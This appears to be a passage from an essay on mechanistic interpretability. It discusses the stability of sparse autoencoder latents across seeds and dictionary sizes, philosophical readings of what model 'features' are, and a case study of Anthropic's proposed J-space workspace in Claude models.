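### Larger and smaller dictionaries

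Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary, and the latents depend on this choice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any size gives a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature divides into smaller parts).

They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If adding a latent made the smaller SAE reconstruct activations more accurately, the latent carried information the smaller SAE lacked. If it made the reconstruction less accurate, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice.

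Both things happened. The 768-latent SAE was incomplete. For example, it had nothing closely resembling the 1,536-latent SAE's latent for the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's average error rose from 2.70 when this latent was inactive to 3.29 when it was active, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

Other latents in the larger SAEs were variations on latents in the smaller ones. An earlier study had found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, that split into three latents in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. This split seems to show larger SAEs picking out finer detail, but Leask and colleagues also found latents that resembled several latents in a smaller SAE at once, as a "red square" latent would resemble both "red" and "square". They attribute these combinations to the sparsity penalty.

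To look for such combinations, they trained another SAE on the directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had to rebuild each direction from about four of its own 2,304 directions. It rebuilt the direction of a latent for Albert Einstein from directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E. They then gave a language model descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

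This is good evidence that the directions of related latents have something in common, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 represents Einstein by combining its representations of scientists and Germans. A network could use a single direction for Einstein that happens to lie close to its direction for scientists. The meta-SAE also favours sparse combinations, so it may introduce divisions that aren't in GPT-2, and it accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions.

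A dictionary can also contain redundant latents, meaning different latents with nearly identical output directions. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined hundreds of SAEs for this redundancy. They also measured each latent's dominance, its average share of the total strength of all the latents on a token. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten latents that fired most often had a median combined share of 7.8%, and in some SAEs more than 30%. With equal shares, ten latents in the smallest dictionary would have 0.25%.

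Zhang and Wang report that the most dominant latents are less interpretable and more redundant than others. An average over all latents can hide this, because it weights a latent that contributes to nearly every activation the same as one that rarely fires. If the most frequent latents are also the most consistent across seeds, some of the latents that reappear most reliably may be among the least interpretable.

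Duplicates could also affect the counts. If one SAE has two copies of a latent and another SAE has one, a nearest-match search will count both copies as having reappeared. Gerasimov and colleagues checked for this by pairing each latent with only one partner and got almost the same matches, so duplicates probably did not distort their results much.

### Different axes in the same subspace

When a latent does not reappear, the new SAE may have failed to capture something, or may represent the same information along different axes. In the two-number example, an SAE with rotated axes loses no information, although its dictionary contains neither of the original axes.

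Gerasimov and colleagues tested this possibility on artificial data with 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the directions varied widely, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds found the first 80 almost every time. A latent for one of the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs, although the SAEs kept finding roughly the same plane. Many different small sets of directions can describe activations in a plane, and each run found a different set.

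Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. The directions of the unstable latents filled about 60% of the available dimensions, on a measure that allows for uneven spread, compared with 80% for the stable latents. The subspace from one run fitted the unstable latents of other runs nearly as well as those of its own run. This alone is not very surprising, because two subspaces that each fill 60% of a space must overlap. In a better test, a classifier trained to recognise the directions of unstable latents in one SAE did almost as well on a different SAE, so the unstable latents of different runs tend to lie in the same region.

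Some of these regions might correspond to features with more than one dimension, such as the circle of weekdays. Any two perpendicular axes in the plane of that circle can describe it, and an SAE has to divide it up somehow. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim this explains every unstable latent.

They also found that unstable latents matter less. Removing some stable latents from the SAE's reconstruction did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions, than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable latents because these fire less often. The results were averages over all kinds of text, so a latent for a rare topic could be important whenever that topic came up and still barely affect the average.

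If stable latents are better, researchers can collect them from many runs. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from the latents that reappeared most often, then trained these SAEs briefly. The new SAEs were about as accurate as ordinary ones and contained far fewer unstable latents.

### Random networks and random SAEs

An SAE might produce plausible latents from almost anything. Heap and colleagues tested this on language models with random weights and found that the latents sometimes scored as well for interpretability as those from trained models. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so an SAE can find latents that fire on particular words, and such latents are easy to describe.

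Korznikov and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the two controls test different sources of apparent interpretability. A random model shows how much of a score comes from the text and the structure of the network, while a partly random SAE shows how much comes from the SAE's training. If a partly random SAE scored as well as a trained one, the score would not be evidence that training had found the right directions.

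Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their study on a GPT-2 with random weights. Explanation scores could still be high, but few latents were stable across runs. Stability therefore distinguished the trained model from the untrained one, which explanation scores would not reliably have done. This is the best evidence that stable latents depend on something the model has learned, and that SAEs do not produce the same latents regardless of what they are trained on.

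The result does not identify what the model learned. Training might give the activations a structure that SAEs reliably divide into the same pieces, even though the model's later layers use different pieces.

### Do different models represent things alike?

If different models have the same features, those features are less likely to be accidents of one model's training. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. In one test, they compared which items each model represents as close together. More capable language models agreed better with models trained on images, even though the two had learned from different kinds of data.

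This kind of agreement does not show that the models have the same features, because rotating the axes does not change the distances between points. In the two-number example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1.41 apart whichever axes we use. Two models could therefore match completely in which things they represent as similar, even if SAEs describe them with quite different latents.

In a more direct comparison from 2025, Junxuan Wang and colleagues identified corresponding SAE latents in language models with different architectures. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. In these studies, the algorithm that a circuit implements stayed relatively consistent during training and across models of different sizes, even when different components carried it out. Hu,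 Jiang and colleagues suggest that researchers treat the choice between neurons, latents, subspaces and circuits as a hypothesis, and revise it if something at another level proves more stable.

### What agreement can rule out

When the same latent appears in 95 SAEs with different seeds, we can be fairly confident that it is not an accident of the random initial weights. But those SAEs share their training data, architecture and method of limiting active latents, any of which could still be the reason the latent recurs.

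Suppose p is 0.2 in the two-number example, and the next layer of the network uses only the sum of the two numbers. The network then treats (1, 0) and (0, 1) identically. Every SAE that reaches the lowest penalty will still have one latent for each of the original axes, and none will have a latent for the sum. These SAEs would all find the same two features, even though the network does not distinguish between them.

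In 2024 Nikita Balagansky and colleagues matched latents between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models, using a public collection of SAEs. Every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, as Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that trained them. Some of the matches may therefore be an artefact of the shared seed rather than a reflection of the models.

Low overlap between two SAEs shows that at least one of their dictionaries is not a complete and unique list of the model's features, but it does not show that any particular latent is spurious. If each SAE has room for half of the features, the two could have few latents in common even though every latent corresponds to a real feature.

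Perrin's measurements of Avogadro's number were convincing because his methods relied on different physics. Training another SAE with a new seed is more like repeating one of his experiments with the same apparatus. A closer parallel would be to find the same direction without a sparsity penalty, for example by taking the difference between average activations on texts with and without a property. If that direction matched a stable latent, and patching it changed the model's answers as expected on many prompts, the penalty would be unlikely to explain the agreement. Both methods still assume that a feature is a single direction.

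## How literally to read claims about features

Researchers can agree about every measurement of a latent and still disagree about what they have found. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, because both are unseen things that researchers posit to explain what they see. But they point out that people who study neural networks have advantages no physicist has: they can observe every number in a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any number they like.

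### What is in doubt

The main difference between features and electrons is that only arithmetic produces the numbers in a network. Anyone with enough patience could do that arithmetic on paper, so a constructive empiricist has nothing to be agnostic about. Nobody can doubt that a given direction exists either, because every direction in activation space exists, as every compass bearing does, including those nobody will ever use.

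People can question how to divide the activations into units and what each unit represents. Constellations raise a similar question about division. The five bright stars of Cassiopeia are real, but they form a W only from our position, since some are several times as far away as others. The stars of the Pleiades are a group wherever we stand, because gravity holds them together. A realist about a latent thinks it is more like the Pleiades than Cassiopeia.

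The second doubt is about whether researchers have correctly identified what a feature represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that researchers use "feature" both for something inside a model, such as a direction, and for what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Researchers could be right about the vehicle but wrong about the content, for example if they found a direction that affects a model's answers but gave it the wrong label.

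### Features as parts of the computation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the most realist reading. They argue that a network that performs well on new inputs must have learned some of the structure in its training data, and that its internal steps therefore amount to an explanation of its answers that researchers can extract. They call a proposed explanation "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer, so predicting the right outputs is not enough.

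One program might add up the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both give 5,050, but the first produces the running totals 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, while the second produces 10,100 before halving it. Someone who thinks the first program uses the multiplication formula will predict its output correctly but be wrong about how it works.

Researchers need a way to translate a network's activations into the intermediate values of an explanation. If a layer's activations are different for every input, a large enough lookup table could translate them into those values for any explanation. Putnam's argument against metaphysical realism used the same freedom to reinterpret a theory's words. Researchers usually avoid the problem by allowing only simple translations, such as reading a value along one direction, much as Lewis answered Putnam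 by preferring natural classes. This assumes that the network's own variables are simple in the same way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that anyone who uses an SAE has already assumed that features are directions and that few are active at once.

On a more ambitious version of this reading, a network's whole computation consists of such directions and people can understand each one by itself, so a large enough catalogue of features would describe the network completely. Critics call this the strong feature hypothesis. They accept that networks represent many things as directions, but they have several objections to the idea of a complete catalogue.

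One objection is that a variable can have a clear role without standing for anything in the input. Many computer programs contain a counter that records how many times a step has run. If a network had such a counter, reading the texts that activated it would tell us little, because its meaning would depend on the rest of the procedure. Another objection is that identifying a feature may leave most of what we want to explain unexplained. A network with a feature for Arabic might recognise the language from the alphabet alone or from the grammar as well, and these would be very different abilities.

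The deepest objection comes from Dennett, who argued that a system can have knowledge without representing it explicitly. A chess player might look up the rule for moving a knight, but must then apply it. If applying a rule always required another rule, the player would need infinitely many, so at some point the player must simply be able to apply one. Similarly, a chess program may search through thousands of continuations and choose the move that did best on average, without any single part of the program representing the reason for that choice.

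These objections do not count against any particular feature, but they show that finding a feature is much better evidence than failing to find one. It would be useful to find a direction that represents deception, but failing to find one in a catalogue of a model's features would not show that the model cannot deceive.

### Features as tools

Williams and colleagues reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and no single level is the correct one. A neuron's firing is one step in a larger mechanism and also the result of a smaller one, the opening and closing of ion channels. They conclude that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by how well it matches a network's "real" structure.

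This view is more moderate than instrumentalism, though it sounds similar. A thorough instrumentalist would say a feature is only a device for predicting and steering the model. Williams and colleagues still want explanations that identify causes inside the network, and they do not treat smaller mechanisms as more real than larger ones.

That position is hard to maintain if the device works well. Suppose that changing a direction alters a model's answers as expected on hundreds of prompts that played no part in finding it. The obvious explanation is that later layers respond to that direction. This is a small-scale version of Putnam's miracle argument, with the added advantage that researchers can check the explanation by following the arithmetic through the later layers.

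### Features as positions in a geometry

On another reading, what is real is a subspace, or the relations among many directions, rather than any single direction. The main evidence is that SAEs trained with different seeds can learn different latents but find roughly the same subspace. Hu and colleagues give a parallel from neuroscience. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers can still tell which task an animal is doing after they leave out all the neurons that individually respond to the task, so looking only for those neurons would miss the information in the rest.

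Hu and colleagues also warn that an intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but permanently destroying the region disrupts singing only for a while. The sudden change disturbs other regions that normally receive signals from the silenced one. Language models can also partly compensate when researchers remove a component. This is a problem for every reading of features that relies on steering or ablation.

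*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) defends a relational view of meaning, arguing that language models represent a word's meaning by how close the word is to other words. On this view, two models with different numbers of dimensions can represent the same meaning if the word has the same nearest neighbours in both. SAEs seem to threaten this view because they suggest that a word's meaning is a sum of parts, so that "king" might combine *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*.

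Grindrod replies that rebuilding an activation from latents does not show that the latents are parts of a meaning. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, many strips would be identical and we could combine them to rebuild words, but no strip would be part of a word's meaning. He also examines the word "growing" in the third sentence of *Moby Dick*, where only four latents in one small SAE contributed noticeably. The strongest responded to forms of "grow", and the others responded to words ending in "-ing", words connected with the first person, and verbs about the body. These latents describe how the word is used, but they hardly break its meaning into simpler meanings.

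He concludes that features belong in the same network of similarities as words, not at a more basic level. This is a good argument against treating latents as a dictionary of basic meanings. But a direction could be an important part of a computation without being part of what any word means. Similarly, if a machine did something different whenever it detected a certain strip of paper, the strip would matter to how the machine worked.

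The relational view also faces Newman's objection to structural realism. A complete list of which words are close to which does not by itself establish that any of them is about salt or kings. Grindrod mentions that some philosophers see a similar gap between language models' representations and the world.

### Features as real patterns

Dennett's account of real patterns offers a compromise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi supply part of it, since they think a good explanation compresses what it explains. They add that compression is not enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original and explains nothing. We could extend Dennett's test to features and call a feature real if using it gives a shorter description that also holds for new inputs. Two SAEs with different latents could then both have found something real, as Jones and Brown do in Dennett's example when they use different patterns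 to bet on the same dots.

But we have to say whether the pattern is in the activations or in the computation. Activations may contain a regularity that later layers don't use. That regularity would shorten a description of the activations without helping to describe how the network reaches its answers. A feature therefore supports a claim about the computation only if it shortens the description of what the network does next.

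### Putnam's three questions

Putnam's 1982 distinctions suggest three questions about features: whether their content reduces to physical facts, whether there is one correct decomposition, and whether terms for them keep their referents as methods improve. Williams and colleagues, Grindrod, and Hu and colleagues do not ask these questions together. Interpretability researchers already debate something close to the second, while the first and third mostly require extending Putnam's arguments to a new case.

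A feature's vehicle is plainly a matter of physics and arithmetic. Its content is less straightforward. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when activations represent a property:

1. They carry information about the property.
2. The network uses this information, so that removing it makes the network worse at its task.
3. The network can misrepresent. Copying the information into the activations for an input that lacks the property makes the network more likely to treat that input as having it.

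Researchers can test all three conditions without assuming anything about meaning, so this is the kind of account that Field demanded of materialists. But it does not settle every case. The latent that fires on both "coffee" and "coffin" could be misrepresenting coffins as coffee or correctly representing the letters "coff". Experiments can narrow this down, but the second condition depends on a task that somebody has to choose. Putnam similarly argued that what we call the cause of the forest fire depends on what we want to know. A reduction looks more achievable for features than for human words, because researchers can trace every cause inside the network. The connection between the latent and actual coffee is harder to trace, since it runs through texts that people wrote.

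Published authors disagree on the second question. Williams and colleagues deny that there is one correct decomposition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a unique ideal explanation, but accept that the best explanation for a particular person depends on that person's concepts and aims. For example, guaranteeing that a system is safe requires more precision than steering it roughly. These views are less opposed than they seem, because a network can have one exact description (the full list of its numbers and operations) and many useful summaries.

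Some disagreements between summaries may be merely verbal, like the one between Putnam's logicians, one of whom counted three objects where the other counted seven, but others are substantive. Suppose one SAE has separate latents for colours and shapes, while another has a latent for each combination, such as "red square". An edit that turns red squares blue should also turn red circles blue if the network handles colour separately, but it may not affect circles if the network handles each combination separately. So a realist can give up the idea of a single correct catalogue of features and still say that one catalogue is wrong about a particular network.

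The answer to the third question depends on what "the bridge feature" names. If it names one direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, it will always refer to that direction, but no later model contains it. If it names whatever represents the bridge in a given model, it can refer to a direction in one model and a subspace in another. Putnam's principle of benefit of the doubt helps with small errors. In Grindrod's example of absorption, an SAE has one latent for the name "Lily" and another for all other women's names. A researcher who had labelled the second latent "women's names" would need only to correct the label slightly. But the latent that was labelled as being about climate change and fires on nearly every token is more like phlogiston.

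Terms for what a model represents will therefore probably stay in use longer than terms for the internal structures that represent it, such as directions. This is a weaker kind of convergence than Putnam claimed for "electron", because all electrons are alike, while a direction belongs to one layer of one model.

### A test case: the J-space

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic reported evidence for something larger than a single feature. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the parts of an activation that dispose a model to say particular words, either immediately or later. Their method, the Jacobian lens, does not use an SAE. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each number at the end of a calculation changes when each earlier number changes slightly. For each layer ℓ they computed an average table,

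J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ for token t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's activation for the same token or a later one. They averaged over a thousand texts, so that the result would reflect what an activation generally leads to and not its effect in one context. Combining J_ℓ with the model's final step, which turns activations into scores for words, gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary.

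The J-space is the set of activations we can build by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive strengths. It is not a subspace in the ordinary sense. There are more directions than dimensions, so without a limit on how many we combine, they could probably describe any activation.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" to complete, "spider" ranked high in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions. An activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" would now have 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything at right angles to both directions would stay the same. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the expected new answer 70%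 of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

A swap like this might work equally well outside the J-space. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues located each unstated concept by another method, averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. They divided the resulting direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped each part separately on 90 prompts:

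| Part swapped | Share of variation | Answer changed as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the J-space | Roughly 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | The rest | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space strengths held fixed | The rest | 6% |

So the smaller part had most of the effect, and most of the remainder's effect also passed through the J-space.

Other tasks did not depend on the J-space in this way. When a passage was in Spanish and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the passage's language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

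Beyond these measurements, Gurnee and colleagues posit a workspace, a small set of representations that many parts of the model can use for reporting and for reasoning in several steps. They take the idea from global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences. They think their lens captures the model's "true workspace" only approximately, partly because it has directions only for single tokens. So they can correct their description without giving up the workspace, much as Bohr corrected his description of the electron.

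The lens selects directions by their effect on words, so the connection with speech is partly built into the method. The connection with unstated reasoning is better evidence because the method does not build it in. In a test that did not use the lens, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model blends of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers the activation changed gradually with the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the network it switched sharply from one country to the other. Measurements with the lens had independently put the start of the workspace at about the same depth.

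This evidence supports treating the J-space as a whole as part of the computation, but not each of its directions. The directions correspond to tokens because the researchers defined them that way. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of 80 words from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared in the lens after it had read only the first few. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those it had read were present at any time. In the first case, the model seems to represent the category, which the lens shows as dozens of separate words. "Shark" and "whale" may therefore be no more separate in the model than two axes that an SAE has picked within one plane.

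Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, the neuroscientists who developed the brain theory, drew a similar conclusion in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They thought 25 active concepts was too many to compare with human working memory, which holds three or four items, and suggested that several of the concepts might be facets of one idea. They also said that the sudden, all-or-none entry into the workspace that they find in brains had not yet been fully demonstrated in language models, and proposed testing for it with images of gradually increasing contrast. The experiments with blended names and word lists partly address these points.

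It would count against the workspace if swaps in the remainder redirected reasoning just as often in other models, even with the J-space held fixed. It would also count against it if a lens built from different texts or a different vocabulary picked out a quite different region with the same effects, because that would suggest that the boundary of the J-space depends on the method. Gurnee and colleagues report that their main findings held after several changes to the method. The commentary also includes a replication of some findings on another model by Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

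The most direct test is to suppress the J-space and see what the model can still do. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest directions for each token across many layers, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's public summary says that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which is too strong because the model did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

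Gurnee and colleagues say that the J-space is needed for flexible tasks but not for automatic ones, and they suggest that one could define automatic tasks as those that do not need it. That definition would make the claim impossible to refute, because anything the model did without the J-space would count as automatic. To avoid this, researchers would have to decide which tasks require flexible reasoning before they suppress the J-space.
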